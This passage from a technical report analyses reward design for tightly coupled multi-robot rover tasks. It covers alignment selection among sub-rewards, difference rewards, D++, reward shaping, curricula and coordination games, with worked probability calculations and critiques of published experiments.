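The score depends on G varying around the rover, which rarely happens under tight coupling. One of the 2018 team tests has 30 rovers and 10 POIs in a 50 × 50 world. As a rough estimate, if the observation radius is 4, positions are random, and overlaps and the edges of the world are ignored, the observation circles cover about 20 percent of the area. A rover inside one of them can affect G only if at least two of the other 29 are in the same circle, which has a probability of about 12 percent. A rover at a random position can therefore affect G about 2 percent of the time. In the smaller test, with 18 rovers and 6 POIs in a 25 × 25 world, the same calculation gives at most 19 percent.

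Sampling helps because the program can put rovers anywhere, without needing a policy that already cooperates. An untrained team has to reach a useful arrangement through its own moves, but a program that samples 100,000 rover positions in the larger world would find about 2,000 where G can vary. It could find more by deliberately placing two rovers next to a POI.

How much it helps depends on which worlds the program samples. For testing, Klinkhammer and colleagues start the rovers in a cluster at the center and scatter the POIs around them, so that no rover is likely to observe a POI without moving. If they also used these worlds to build the tree, G would nearly always start at 0 and small perturbations would rarely change it. They do not give the size of the perturbations. Larger ones would more often produce an arrangement where G is above 0, but would be less informative about the rover's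 next step.

The pseudocode seems to move all the rovers at once, which offers another way out of a flat area. Three rovers could enter a POI's radius together and raise G, even though no single move would have raised it. But this brings back the structural credit assignment problem, because the program would give the same credit to the other 27 rovers, whose moves may have been useless.

The nearest-neighbor lookup, by contrast, always returns a label, so where G is flat, a rover uses the label of the state in the tree with the most similar readings. That label is a guess, and the earlier example shows how it can be wrong. A rover would get readings of 0.5 and 0.125 if it were 16 units from a POI worth 8 and two other rovers were beside the POI. State A, with readings of 2.0 and 0.5, is the same scene from 4 units away. The rover should therefore take A's label, "go to POI", but the lookup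 returns B's because all the readings shrink with distance.

The mistake does little harm in this scene because the other rovers are next to the POI, but the lookup doesn't guarantee that such mistakes will be harmless. Comparing the proportions between readings instead of their sizes would match the rover to A exactly, but would ignore how far away everything is. Sampling can therefore find places where G is informative, but it can't make G informative elsewhere. When a rover is far from any possible reward, its choice depends on resemblance between readings and may have little to do with alignment.

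### Comparison with a fixed weighted sum

A simpler approach is to add the sub-rewards with fixed weights and train one policy on the total. Klinkhammer and colleagues describe their method as a weighted sum whose weights change with the state. At each step, the selected sub-reward has all the weight.

The rover between P and Q shows why fixed weights can fail. Moving toward Q raises G, but it lowers the POI reward by 0.81 and raises the team reward by only 0.04. If the weights add up to 1, the weighted sum rises only when the POI reward's weight is below about 5 percent. If we remove P and put two idle rovers 2 units behind the rover, moving toward Q raises G by the same amount, but the POI reward now rises by 0.19 and the team reward falls by 0.10 because the rover is leaving its nearest neighbors. The sum then rises only when the POI reward's weight is above about 34 percent, so no fixed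 weights favor the right move in both cases.

Khadka and colleagues found a similar failure in an experiment with two rovers and two POIs, where each rover's own reward depended on its distance from the nearest POI. A learner that used a fixed mixture of this reward and the team reward settled on a greedy policy in which one rover pursued its nearest POI, which did not achieve the team's objective. Alignment selection would not have solved this if that proxy were the only one available, because it needs at least one sub-reward that is aligned with the team's objective.

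A weighted sum makes more sense when the parts are valuable in themselves and their exchange rate is known. Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues (2019) explain in *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* that designers can combine objectives in advance if they know a function that captures the users' exact preferences and the combined problem remains tractable. They argue that these conditions often don't hold, for example because a patient can't state an exact exchange rate between the chance of a cure and the side effects. In the rover task, the preferences are already known to be G, and nobody wants rovers near each other for its own sake. The problem is that a sub-reward's usefulness for raising G changes from place to place.

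One advantage of fixed weights is that a single policy trained on the weighted sum can learn actions that serve two sub-rewards at once, while a selector has to choose between them.

### Comparison with potential-based shaping

Potential-based shaping adds a bonus to G instead. The designer assigns each state s a potential Φ(s), which estimates how desirable it is to be there. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives a bonus of

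F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, the rate at which later rewards lose weight. Over an episode of T steps, the discounted bonuses largely cancel and leave γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the final state has a potential of 0, the total is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that potential-based bonuses leave the optimal policy unchanged. Without knowing more about the task, a designer can't be sure that other bonuses will do the same. In *Potential-Based Difference Rewards for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Devlin, Yliniemi and colleagues (2014) cite an agent that received a bonus for every step it kept a bicycle balanced and learned to ride in circles instead of going to its destination.

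*Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2011) proves that shaping leaves a team's Nash equilibria unchanged, although it can affect which one the agents reach. Bad equilibria therefore remain. Suppose every POI requires three rovers, and three rovers are each at a different POI, far apart. No rover can raise G alone, so this is an equilibrium with or without shaping. A potential that rewards closeness to the nearest POI could even lead the team to this equilibrium.

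The results also depend on how much the designer knows. Devlin and colleagues tested 100 agents that had to spread themselves over five sections of a beach. Adding shaping to the difference reward D made learning 23.8 times faster in the one-step version, but their potential assigned each agent to a section by the agent's number, which revealed much of the solution. They also proposed a potential that needs no such knowledge, which is G calculated without the agent. Under tight coupling, that potential is also flat when the rest of the team scores nothing. *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* identifies settings in which potential-based shaping often makes performance significantly worse.

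Alignment selection has no guarantee like the one for shaping, because its sub-rewards don't have to be potential-based. For example, "go to POI" keeps rewarding a rover that sits alone at a POI where G is 0. The selector has to switch sub-policies to move the rover on, but it has no memory. As long as the readings stay the same, it chooses the same label and uses the same sub-policy, so a rover that has stopped at a POI will stay there until something else moves.

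## Analysis and experiments on single rewards under tight coupling

Writing seven sub-rewards, training a policy on each and building a tree of alignments is worth the effort only if agents can't learn the same task from one reward, whether that is G, D or a single proxy. In tightly coupled tasks they often can't, mainly because an untrained team rarely has enough agents in the right place at once.

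### How often a random team scores

The estimate below was calculated for this report. It uses the settings of the two 2018 team tests, 18 rovers in a 25 × 25 world and 30 rovers in a 50 × 50 world, and assumes that each rover's position is random and independent of the others. A POI with an observation radius of 4 can be observed from an area of π · 4² ≈ 50.3, so the chance p that a particular rover is within that area is 50.3/625 ≈ 0.0804 in the smaller world and 50.3/2,500 ≈ 0.0201 in the larger one.

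The number of rovers inside the circle follows a binomial distribution. With n rovers and a coupling requirement of three, the POI pays unless zero, one or two rovers are inside:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ − n · p · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ − [n(n − 1)/2] · p² · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻²

- In the smaller world, P = 1 − 0.2211 − 0.3481 − 0.2587 = 0.1721, or about 17 percent.
- In the larger world, P = 1 − 0.5437 − 0.3347 − 0.0996 = 0.0220, or about 2 percent.

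The same method gives the chance for other coupling requirements:

| Coupling requirement | 18 rovers, 25 × 25 | 30 rovers, 50 × 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78% | 46% |
| 2 | 43% | 12% |
| 3 | 17% | 2.2% |
| 4 | 5.1% | 0.3% |
| 6 | 0.2% | 0.003% |

These figures describe an idealized team at a single moment and ignore the edges of the world. A POI in the corner of the smaller world has only a quarter of its circle inside, which lowers its chance from 17 percent to about 0.5 percent. Untrained rovers also don't spread out evenly, since they start in a cluster and move according to their random networks. But an episode has many steps, so a team gets more than one chance.

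The smaller world has six POIs, so about one of them would yield a reward at any given moment. G is therefore not always 0, but it is still a poor learning signal for an individual rover. When a POI does yield a reward, its circle contains 3.4 of the 18 rovers on average, and G gives the same reward to the other 14 or 15, whatever they were doing.

### Why D and a single proxy also fall short

D removes that noise, but it gives no reward to a rover that arrives before its teammates. Suppose a rover waits alone near a POI that needs three rovers. G is 0 with or without this rover, so D is 0, and it stays 0 when a second rover arrives because the POI still needs a third. A rover that drives in circles in an empty corner also gets 0, so evolution doesn't favor the network that found the POI.

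Zerbel and Tumer, in *The Power of Suggestion*, give the example of a table that takes three agents to lift. An agent that tries to lift it before the others have discovered that action gets no reward for doing the right thing. They point out that reward shaping of this kind can only adjust the feedback for actions the agents discover. Dixit, Zerbel and Tumer (2019), in *Dirichlet-Multinomial Counterfactual Rewards for Heterogeneous Multiagent Systems*, likewise describe D as very effective in loosely coupled tasks but extremely sparse in tightly coupled ones.

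A single proxy, by contrast, gives plenty of feedback, but only about part of the task. Suppose the rovers have learned only to form groups of three, so close together that each group is effectively one point. At random positions, six such groups would observe a given POI 40 percent of the time in the smaller world, up from 17 percent for separate rovers. In the larger world, ten groups would raise the chance from 2 to 18 percent. But a group gets its full teaming reward anywhere on the plane, so it has no incentive to move toward a POI.

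"Go to POI" rewards the other half of the task, bringing rovers into range. But it gives the first rover at a POI as much reward as the third, so a rover has no reason to choose the POI where two others are waiting. Klinkhammer and colleagues present their task as one that agents trained on a single reward signal can't learn.

### Imagined partners: D++

One response is to change the reward so that a lone rover gets credit for a good start. In *D++* (2016), Rahmattalabi, Chung and Tumer do this by adding imagined copies of the agent. D compares the world with the agent to the world without it. D++ compares the world as it is to one that has several more of the same agent:

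D₊₊ⁿ(i) = [G(z with n copies of agent i added) − G(z)] / n

Dividing by n makes the reward smaller when more partners are missing. Setting n = −1, which amounts to removing the agent, turns the formula back into D.

D++ alone is not enough, because it drops to 0 once the real agents meet the coupling requirement and extra copies add nothing. The full procedure therefore uses both rewards. In the version that Dixit and colleagues print, it goes as follows:

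1. Calculate D for the agent.
2. Calculate D++ with the largest useful number of copies, which is the coupling requirement minus one.
3. If that value is no higher than D, use D as the reward.
4. Otherwise, add copies one at a time and use the first D++ value that is higher than the one before it.
5. If there is no such value, use D.

Taken literally, the formula gives 0/0 for zero copies, so step 4 works only if the program starts the comparison from 0.

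The table applies the procedure to a POI worth 6 with a coupling requirement of three. All the rovers present are 2 units away from it.

| Rovers present | G | D for each rover | Reward from the full procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

A lone rover needs two copies of itself to complete the observation. They would raise G from 0 to 3, so its reward is 3/2 = 1.5. With two real rovers, one copy is enough and each rover gets 3. With three, the procedure returns D. With four, each rover is replaceable, so the reward falls to 0.

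With D++, a rover gets feedback as soon as it comes within range of a POI by itself. In the earlier table of probabilities, this moves the team from the row for a coupling requirement of three to the row for one, which raises the probability from 2.2 to 46 percent in the larger world. Outside the radius, D++ is as flat as D, because copies of an out-of-range rover are also out of range.

Rahmattalabi and colleagues tested D++ with cooperative coevolution in four versions of the rover task. Two had 12 identical rovers and 10 POIs, with coupling requirements of three and six. The other two had 9 rovers of three types and 15 POIs. In one of these, each POI needed one rover of each type, and in the other, three of one type and one of each other type. They conclude that D++ outperformed both G and D, and that tighter coupling and mixed teams made learning harder with G and D. For the mixed teams,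 they plot the results against the number of times the program calculated G, so the comparison includes the extra calculations D++ needs for imagined worlds.

Later work by Dixit and colleagues qualifies the result for mixed teams. Rovers using standard D++ failed to coordinate in their mixed-team version of the task, with 10 rovers and 18 POIs. They explain that copies of the same rover can't supply a missing type. Their method learns which types of partner to imagine and did over 40 percent better than choosing types at random. The failure of D++ is hard to reconcile fully with the good policies reported for mixed teams in the 2016 experiments, but the tasks and learning methods were different.

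D++ can also rank a rover's options wrongly, as this example with original arithmetic shows. A rover is alone, 2 units from a POI worth 10, while two teammates wait 2 units from a POI worth 4. If the rover stays, its D++ reward is (10/2)/2 = 2.5. If it joins its teammates at the same distance from their POI, the team's score rises from 0 to 4/2 = 2, and the rover's reward is also 2. D++ therefore rewards the rover more for waiting for partners who may never come. D would rank the two options correctly, at 0 and 2. D++ gives up factoredness to provide denser feedback, so it is itself a proxy that ranks options correctly only in some situations.

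Zerbel and Tumer address a related weakness. In their task, standard D++ rewards an agent for finding either a six-sided target that needs six observers or a three-sided one that needs three, although five more partners are much less likely to turn up than two. Zerbel and Tumer add a supervisor that can suggest useless partners for the six-sided target, which reduces the reward to 0, and useful ones for the three-sided target. With these suggestions, the teams converged more reliably on the intended behavior, but the designer has to know in advance which behavior to encourage.

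Like alignment selection, D++ requires the value of G in situations that never occurred, which is its most serious practical limit. Colby, Duchow-Pressley and colleagues (2016), in *Local Approximation of Difference Evaluation Functions*, describe the same obstacle for D. Calculating D exactly requires knowing the form of G and the state and actions of the whole system, and agents usually know neither. In their method, each agent learns to estimate G from its own state and action and the team scores it receives, then subtracts the estimate for a default action from the actual score. This method achieved up to 98 percent of the performance of exact D.

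That solution probably wouldn't work for D++. In the rover task that Colby and colleagues used, a single rover can earn the reward for a POI, so agents have useful scores to learn their estimates from early on. Under tight coupling, nearly all of the first scores would be 0, so an agent would learn to predict 0 everywhere. The estimate also takes only one agent's state and action as input, so it can't represent added copies.

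### Starting with an easier task

Another option is to keep the reward and make the task easier at first. *Curriculum Learning for Tightly Coupled Multiagent Systems* (Rockefeller, Mannion and Tumer, 2019) calls the underlying difficulty a "causality dilemma", in which no agent can learn until the others do the right thing, and the others won't do it until they have learned. A curriculum trains the agents on a series of increasingly difficult tasks. They keep their networks from one task to the next, so some of them already behave usefully when they reach a hard task.

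The target task with printed scores has 30 rovers, 8 POIs and a coupling requirement of six. The POIs are along the edges or at the corners of a square 50 units wide. The rovers start in a central area 5 units wide and must travel about 25 units or more to reach a POI. The reward for a POI is its value divided by the closest distance any rover reaches while enough rovers are there.

Rockefeller and colleagues tried two curricula:

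- The coupling curriculum starts with a requirement of one rover for 250 generations, then two for 250, and then three, four and five for 500 each. After that, the requirement is six for the rest of the trial.
- The size curriculum keeps the requirement at six but starts with a square 10 units wide. It increases the width by 10 units every 500 generations until it reaches 50.

Both take 2,000 generations to reach the target task. The rovers trained by cooperative coevolution, with 50 networks per rover, and the scores are averages over 50 trials with 95 percent confidence intervals:

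| Curriculum | Trained on G | Trained on D |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 ± 0.0 | 0 ± 0.0 |
| Coupling | 9 ± 1.0 | 14.0 ± 0.84 |
| Size | 10 ± 1.1 | 14 ± 1.0 |

Without a curriculum, D was no better than G because both were always 0. With a curriculum, the rovers learned from either reward, and D was clearly better. The "up to 56%" improvement in the paper's abstract matches the increase from 9 with G to 14 with D under the coupling curriculum. The gain from the curriculum itself can't be expressed as a percentage because the score without one was 0.

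Rockefeller and colleagues report that curricula raised final performance on all their tasks, and that on most of them agents learned only with a curriculum. However, their paper is a three-page abstract that gives numbers for just one task, so the size of the effect on the others is unknown. They also wrote each curriculum by hand for its task.

Given the probabilities above, the complete failure without a curriculum is unsurprising. With a radius of 4 and random positions, 30 rovers in a 50 × 50 world would satisfy a coupling requirement of six at a given POI about once in 40,000 placements. For a requirement of one, the chance is 46 percent. The coupling curriculum raises the requirement from one to six, one rover at a time, so at each step the team has to bring only one more rover to a POI than it already can.

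A curriculum also uses several imperfect objectives, since the score with a requirement of one is a proxy for the score with six. But the designer switches between them on a fixed schedule during training, regardless of where a rover is. The early stages can also teach rovers habits they later have to unlearn. With a requirement of one, a second rover at the same distance from a POI gets a D of 0, which encourages rovers to spread out, but the final task requires them to gather. In the one task with published scores, evolution worked despite this conflict.

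More recently, Aydeniz and colleagues tried to improve exploration by giving each agent an extra reward. This reward depends on how the likelihood of the team's combined observation changes when the agent's latest observation replaces its previous one. They estimate these likelihoods from the team's stored observations, so the method doesn't need the form of G. Their hardest rover tests have one distant POI and exactly as many rovers as it requires, from three to six. Agents with the new reward learned to observe the POI, while agents that explored using only their own observations failed.

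The source of the gain is less clear than the comparison suggests. In the rover tests, Aydeniz and colleagues multiply the extra reward by the POI's value when a rover enters its radius, which builds in a form of "go to POI". Their explanation also seems inconsistent with their algorithm. They write that an agent earns more when its observation fits the team's joint behavior, but the algorithm's final step reverses the sign, so unfamiliar observations earn more. They did not compare the method with D, D++ or a curriculum. Fitness critics also give a team something to learn from, by replacing a flat G with a learned estimate.

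### Miscoordination under a correct reward

All these remedies address missing feedback. Even when every agent receives frequent and correct feedback, a team can fail because the agents choose at the same time without knowing what the others will choose, and a better reward doesn't solve that problem.

*Action-Graph Policies* (Gupta, Hare and colleagues, 2026) isolates tight coupling in a game without movement, delay or sparse rewards. Each of six agents sees a private random number between 0 and 1, which might represent a drone's battery level, and then decides whether to act. The team gets +1 if only the two agents with the highest numbers act, and −1 otherwise.

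If an agent sees only its own number, a natural rule is to act when the number is above some threshold. The best common threshold is 2/3, so that each agent acts with probability 1/3 and two act on average. The team succeeds if exactly two numbers are above the threshold, because those two must then be the highest. The probability is

15 · (1/3)² · (2/3)⁴ ≈ 0.329

where 15 is the number of possible pairs. Suppose the numbers are 0.95, 0.81, 0.74, 0.40, 0.22 and 0.10. Three agents act and the team loses, although each one followed the best common rule and the reward was exactly the designer's objective.

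Gupta and colleagues trained seven existing methods on this game, with success rates from 23.2 percent for QMIX to 45.0 percent for deep coordination graphs (DCG), which learns values for pairs of agents' actions. Their own method, Action-Graph Policies, succeeded 95.7 percent of the time. It represents each possible action of each agent as a node in a network and passes information between the nodes before the agents act. Without the links between different agents, its performance fell to about the level of the other methods. In a variant with an extra penalty when two agents with similar numbers both act, Action-Graph Policies still succeeded about 96 percent of the time, while the other methods did worse than before.

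The limit of 0.329 assumes that all the agents act with the same probability. Gupta and colleagues also calculate this kind of limit for a simpler problem, in which exactly two of five drones must climb, no matter which two, and get 0.3456. But if drones 1 and 2 always climb and the others never do, the team succeeds every time without any communication. Fixed roles don't help in the game with private numbers because the agents there need information about each other. A fixed pair would be the right one only once in 15 rounds.

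Action-Graph Policies supplies that information, since the nodes encode all the agents' observations. Much of its advantage over QMIX, whose agents act only on their own observations, probably comes from sharing observations in this way. Communication may also explain why DCG exceeded the limit. Gupta and colleagues attribute that result to random variation and training effects, but they also mention that DCG's agents can pass messages when they act, and the limit doesn't apply to agents that do so.

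Rovers face a version of the same problem. Suppose 30 rovers have learned from a good proxy to go to a POI and stay there, and each chooses one of 10 POIs at random. If a POI needs at least three rovers to yield a reward, the chance that a given POI attracts enough is about 59 percent, so on average about four of the ten would yield nothing. A controller could send three rovers to each and collect from all ten. With 8 POIs and a coupling requirement of six, the chance that a given POI attracts enough rovers is only about 16 percent, while a controller could fill five of the eight.

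The comparison with the game is imperfect because rovers sense each other and can change course over many steps. A rover that finds a POI crowded can leave for another. But under alignment selection, several rovers may still switch to the same POI at once, as in the earlier example with four rovers at one POI and two at another. To avoid this, a rover would have to know where its teammates are heading, but its eight sensor readings show only where they are now.

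## Small constructed scenes and maps of alignment

A team's score depends on which sub-reward each rover follows, but also on its teammates' moves, the quality of the sub-policies and luck. To test the choice of sub-reward separately from these other factors, researchers have mapped where a reward agrees with G and built small scenes in which the right choice is obvious.

### Maps of one reward at a time

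Agogino and Tumer (2005), in *Multi-Agent Reward Analysis for Learning in Noisy Domains*, wanted to predict which reward would train a team well without having to run the training. They drew two maps for each candidate reward, one of its factoredness and one of its learnability, as follows:

1. Let the rovers move at random and record the states they encounter.
2. At each state, estimate the reward's factoredness and learnability from a sample of alternative states.
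3. Place each state on a plane. Its horizontal position is the sum of the rover's four POI sensors, and its vertical position is the sum of its four rover sensors.
4. Divide the plane into squares and average the values in each one.

A plus sign on the factoredness map marks a square where the reward agrees with G more often than chance, and a minus sign marks one where it agrees less often. The bottom right corner represents a rover with many POIs and few teammates nearby. Because the axes are sensor readings rather than locations, the same map can cover worlds with different layouts.

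The tests used 30 rovers on a plane of 100 by 115 units. The rovers started near the middle and had 15 steps, and the simulation added 10 percent noise to every movement. One rover was enough to observe a point of interest (POI). The static world always had 15 POIs worth 3 each on the left and one worth 10 on the right. The dynamic world had 100 POIs of equal value, placed at new random positions every episode.

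Agogino and Tumer compared four rewards: G, D, a solo reward, and a local version of D. The solo reward gives a rover the value G would have if that rover were the only one in the world. The local version of D counts only teammates within 10 units of the rover, an area of less than 3 percent of the plane.

In the static world, the solo reward had high learnability everywhere but was reliably factored only where a rover had many POIs and few teammates nearby. G was fully factored, but its learnability was low except close to POIs. D did well on both maps. The local version was somewhat less factored than D, but more learnable near POIs because distant teammates no longer affected it. Agogino and Tumer therefore expected it to do even better than D. In the dynamic world, the faults of G and the solo reward were worse, and the local version lost most of its advantage in learnability.

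The learning trials matched these expectations:

| Reward | Static world | Dynamic world |
|---|---|---|
| G | Slow, but eventually better than the solo reward | Poor |
| Solo reward | Fast at first, then mediocre | Worst, and declined with training |
| D | Very good | Best |
| Local version of D | Best | Good |

A second kind of map, drawn on the plane of the static world, explains the solo reward's mediocre result. It shows a strip between the left and right groups of POIs where the solo reward disagrees with G more often than chance. Suppose a rover is halfway between the two groups, 30 units from each. For simplicity, treat the 15 POIs on the left, worth 45 in total, as a single point that another rover is already observing from close up. The POI on the right is worth 10, and no other rover is closer to it. In this version, a POI contributes its value divided by the squared distance,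 so the solo reward is 45/900 + 10/900 ≈ 0.061. If the rover moves 5 units to the right, the solo reward falls to 45/1,225 + 10/625 ≈ 0.053, while G rises by about 0.005. A rover that learns from the solo reward therefore turns back toward the crowded side.

In the abstract of their 2005 paper, Agogino and Tumer report that their method selects a good reward for the dynamic world about 100 times faster than full simulation. They put the speedup at 10 to 100 times in the conclusion, and at 100 again in the 2008 journal version. The 2005 paper includes no run times, so tenfold is the safer figure. The speedup also excludes the designer's work of choosing the axes, deciding which parts of the map matter, and judging how much factoredness to give up for more learnability.

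The local version of D shows why that judgment can be difficult. It disagreed with G in more places than D did, yet it trained a better team in the static world. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), a study of how proxy rewards affect policy-gradient training, makes a related criticism of standard accuracy measures. These measures count any departure from the true reward as harmful, although different errors affect training in different ways.

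Researchers still rate rewards without training on them, for much the same reason as in 2005. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) rates learned rewards by how they rank trajectories, because training a policy in its test environments takes substantial resources and finding an optimal one is intractable. But a good rating does not guarantee a good policy, as the earlier five-action example showed. Agogino and Tumer's evidence is stronger because they also ran the learning trials. However, their maps require G, and Muslimani and colleagues note that access to a true reward function is often impractical.

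A companion study, *Efficient Evaluation Functions for Evolving Coordination* (Agogino and Tumer, 2008), quantified the same two properties for evolved rovers. Rewards that did well on both outperformed G by up to 400 percent, and the advantage grew in larger and noisier problems and when the rovers communicated less.

### Three scenes with two sub-rewards

The 2005 maps help a designer choose one reward for the whole task. But the map of the solo reward also shows that a reward can be right in one part of the world and wrong in another, and alignment selection relies on this. Klinkhammer and colleagues introduce the idea with three drawings of a rover that has two sub-policies, "go to rover" and "go to POI", and can use only one at a time. In these scenes, a POI needs two rovers instead of three.

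- In the first scene, there is another rover on one side and an empty POI on the other. If the rover joins its teammate, they are together in a place where there is nothing to observe. If it goes to the POI, it is alone there. Neither sub-policy earns anything.
- In the second scene, one teammate is off to the left, away from any POI, and another is already within range of a POI. "Go to rover" would take the rover to the teammate on the left and earn nothing. "Go to POI" makes it the second rover at the POI, and the team scores.
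- In the third scene, a teammate is within range of one POI, and another POI on the right is empty. "Go to POI" would take the rover to the empty one. "Go to rover" takes it to its teammate and therefore into range of the useful POI.

The choices are sensible, but they depend on where each sub-policy eventually takes the rover, while the alignment score compares single moves. So in the second scene, the score can select "go to POI" only once the rover is close enough to enter the circle in one step. An undated project page, *analyzing the alignment of multi agent ad hoc teams*, reports alignment of roughly 80 percent for single states and 55 percent for trajectories, which is weak evidence that the difference matters in practice.

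Also, the only reason the first scene has no right answer is that the teammate stays still. If both rovers used "go to POI", they would meet there and score.

### The two-cluster test

Klinkhammer and colleagues then built a simulated world with the same kind of choice, with two clusters separated by an empty area. Each POI needs three rovers. The left cluster has many rovers but only one POI, which already has two rovers next to it. The right cluster has many POIs, but only one of them has rovers nearby. The test rover starts at a random position around the middle, somewhat closer to one side, and has the same two sub-policies.

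On the left, the correct choice is "go to POI", which can only lead to the useful POI. Most of the rovers there are too far from that POI to help, so "go to rover" may lead to the wrong ones. On the right, "go to rover" is correct because it leads to the pair of rovers that needs a third, while "go to POI" may lead to any of several empty POIs.

Klinkhammer and colleagues froze the world at a single time step, moved the test rover to positions all over it, and marked which sub-reward had the higher alignment score at each position. The paper's caption and main text assign the map's two colors in opposite ways but give the same result. "Go to POI" is the most aligned around the useful POI at the lower left, and "go to rover" is the most aligned around the useful pair at the upper right. Both match the intended answers.

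Much of the map, probably including the empty middle where the rover starts, is blank because G is flat there. A rover that sets off in the right direction from there must be relying on the stored label of a similar state, which the map doesn't test. Klinkhammer and colleagues don't report how often the rover reached the right POI.

On the lower left of the map, the two sub-rewards are mixed in a patch at the edge of the "go to POI" area. Klinkhammer and colleagues explain that both are about equally good there, but "go to rover" gets worse closer in because the nearest rovers are not in the direction of the POI. The test rover may then travel along the edge of the circle or leave it.

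Suppose a POI is worth 6 and two rovers are 1 unit from it, on the side away from the test rover. The test rover is 3.9 units from the POI, just inside the circle, so G is 6 divided by the average distance of 1.97, or about 3.05. The test rover's nearest teammate is 3.1 units away from it, almost at a right angle to the direction of the POI, and just outside the circle. If the test rover heads for this teammate, G first rises slightly, to 3.14, then drops to 0 when the rover leaves the circle after about 2.6 units. If it heads for the POI instead, G reaches 6 when it is 1 unit away. For small moves, the alignment score is 1 toward the POI and about 0.59 toward the teammate, so following the higher score takes the rover toward the POI, even though both moves raise G at first.

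The mixed patch is harder to reconcile with the formula that Klinkhammer and colleagues print for "go to POI", which counts only POIs within the observation radius. On the left, only one POI can be that close, so G and the "go to POI" reward both depend only on the test rover's distance from it, and neither rises when the rover moves away. "Go to POI" would therefore agree with G whenever two moves differ in G, and "go to rover" could match that agreement but never exceed it. On the right, the printed formula would reward the wrong moves only where an empty POI was also within 4 units. The map makes more sense if the program also counted more distant POIs. That would fit the paper's remark that the reward is high for moving toward any of several POIs, but Klinkhammer and colleagues don't say so directly.

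*Learning Independently-Obtainable Reward Functions*, a single-agent study from 2019, splits the reward of Atari games into several learned parts and colors the places where each part gives reward. For Assault, for example, the images show the horizontal position of the agent's laser. The parts generally gave reward in separate regions. These images show where a sub-reward can be earned, which may differ from where following it would raise G. But the study also measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how completely each reward went to a single part. A number for the whole game is easier to check than a visual impression of one map, and the two-cluster test has no equivalent measure.

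The test shows that the score can pick the intended sub-reward in a scene with one right answer. This is useful because a score that failed here would be unlikely to work anywhere else. But a much simpler rule would also pass. A rover could go toward whichever kind of object is scarcer nearby, which is the POI on the left and the rovers on the right, without calculating any alignment. To distinguish the score from this rule, the test would need a third cluster with many rovers far from a single empty POI. The simple rule would send the rover to that POI, where it would earn nothing.

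A random choice between two sub-rewards is right half the time. The team trials use seven sub-rewards, some of them nearly the same, such as the shared-team and exclusive-team rewards for groups of three. The map doesn't show how well the score separates such similar rewards.

The map also keeps the two rovers at the useful POI until a third arrives. In a real team, one of them could switch sub-policies and leave before then.

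## Team trials of alignment selection

The main evidence that alignment selection improves a team's score comes from trials that Klinkhammer and colleagues presented at a workshop in Stockholm in July 2018. All the rovers in these trials move and choose at the same time, each with seven sub-policies, whereas in the two-cluster test one rover chooses between two sub-policies while everything else stands still.

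### The sub-rewards and their training

Six of the seven sub-rewards are for gathering. For a team of three, the shared-team reward is

R = Σₐ 1 / [(δₐ₁ + δₐ₂) / 2]

where δₐ₁ and δₐ₂ are the distances from rover a to its nearest and second-nearest teammates. A rover contributes only if both are within a set radius. The exclusive-team reward uses the same term but counts each rover toward only one team.

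Suppose four rovers are at the corners of a square with sides of about 1 unit. Each has two neighbors about 1 unit away, so the shared reward is 4. The exclusive reward is 1, because one team uses three of the rovers and leaves the fourth without teammates. The fourth rover could stay for the shared reward, but it adds nothing to the exclusive one.

Both formulas sum the terms over all rovers. If training used them as printed, every rover got the same fitness, so the structural credit assignment problem returned on a small scale, although feedback was far more frequent than with G.

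Klinkhammer and colleagues trained the sub-policies in these worlds:

| Sub-reward | Rovers | POIs | World width | Steps | Coupling | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Go to POI" | 1 | 3 | 30 | 25 | 1 | 4 |
| Shared team | 2 | 0 | 40 | 20 | 1 | 4 |
| Shared team | 3 | 0 | 40 | 30 | 2 | 4 |
| Exclusive team | 6 | 0 | 40 | 20 | 2 | 2 |
| Exclusive team | 9 | 0 | 40 | 25 | 3 | 3 |
| Exclusive team | 12 | 0 | 40 | 30 | 4 | 4 |

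The text mentions seven sub-rewards, but the table has only six rows. The missing one is probably the shared team of four. "Coupling" also seems to have two meanings in the table. In the shared rows, which cover training with two and three rovers, it seems to mean the number of teammates a rover needs. In the exclusive rows, it seems to mean the size of the whole team, because the 6, 9 and 12 rovers are enough for three teams of two, three and four respectively.

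The text and the table also disagree about the training worlds. According to the text, the "go to POI" policy was trained with one POI, and the team policies were trained in worlds that contained POIs. The table lists three POIs for the "go to POI" policy and none for the team policies. If the table is right, the team policies always read 0 on their four POI sensors during training, and evolution never tuned those sensors' weights. One of the test worlds has 30 POIs worth 7 on average. A rover in the middle of it would read about 3.7 on each POI sensor, assuming the sensors reach across the whole world. A policy trained to join teammates might then move in a direction mostly unrelated to where its teammates are.

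Klinkhammer and colleagues also do not explain how they distributed the trained networks among the rovers. Training produced one "go to POI" network and six networks for exclusive pairs, but the test teams had up to 30 rovers.

### The test worlds

The trials used three kinds of world, all with a coupling requirement of three:

| World | Rovers | POIs | Steps | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 × 25 | 18 | 6 | 30 | Chart |
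| 50 × 50 | 30 | 10 | 45 | Chart |
| 50 × 50 | 10 | 30 | 45 | None published |

The rovers start together in the middle, with the POIs scattered at random around them.

The two worlds with published results both have exactly three rovers per POI, so a team could do very well by sending three rovers to each POI and leaving them there. With 10 rovers and 30 POIs, the team can observe at most three separate POIs at a time and has to keep moving to observe more. That setup would have tested a known weakness of the method, since the selector has no memory and nothing prompts a rover that has stopped at a POI to leave.

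Scoring by chance is also harder in the unpublished world. Ten rovers at random positions would satisfy the coupling requirement at about 0.03 of the 30 POIs on average, compared with 0.22 of the 10 POIs in the world with 30 rovers. Klinkhammer and colleagues nevertheless present the 30-rover world as the one that brings out the effects of tight coupling, because the rovers have a large space in which to agree on a POI.

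### Baselines and results

Klinkhammer and colleagues compared selection with several other kinds of team:

- Teams trained by cooperative coevolution on G or on D.
- Teams trained by transfer. They learned from G with a coupling requirement of one, and their networks then seeded training with a requirement of two and finally three.
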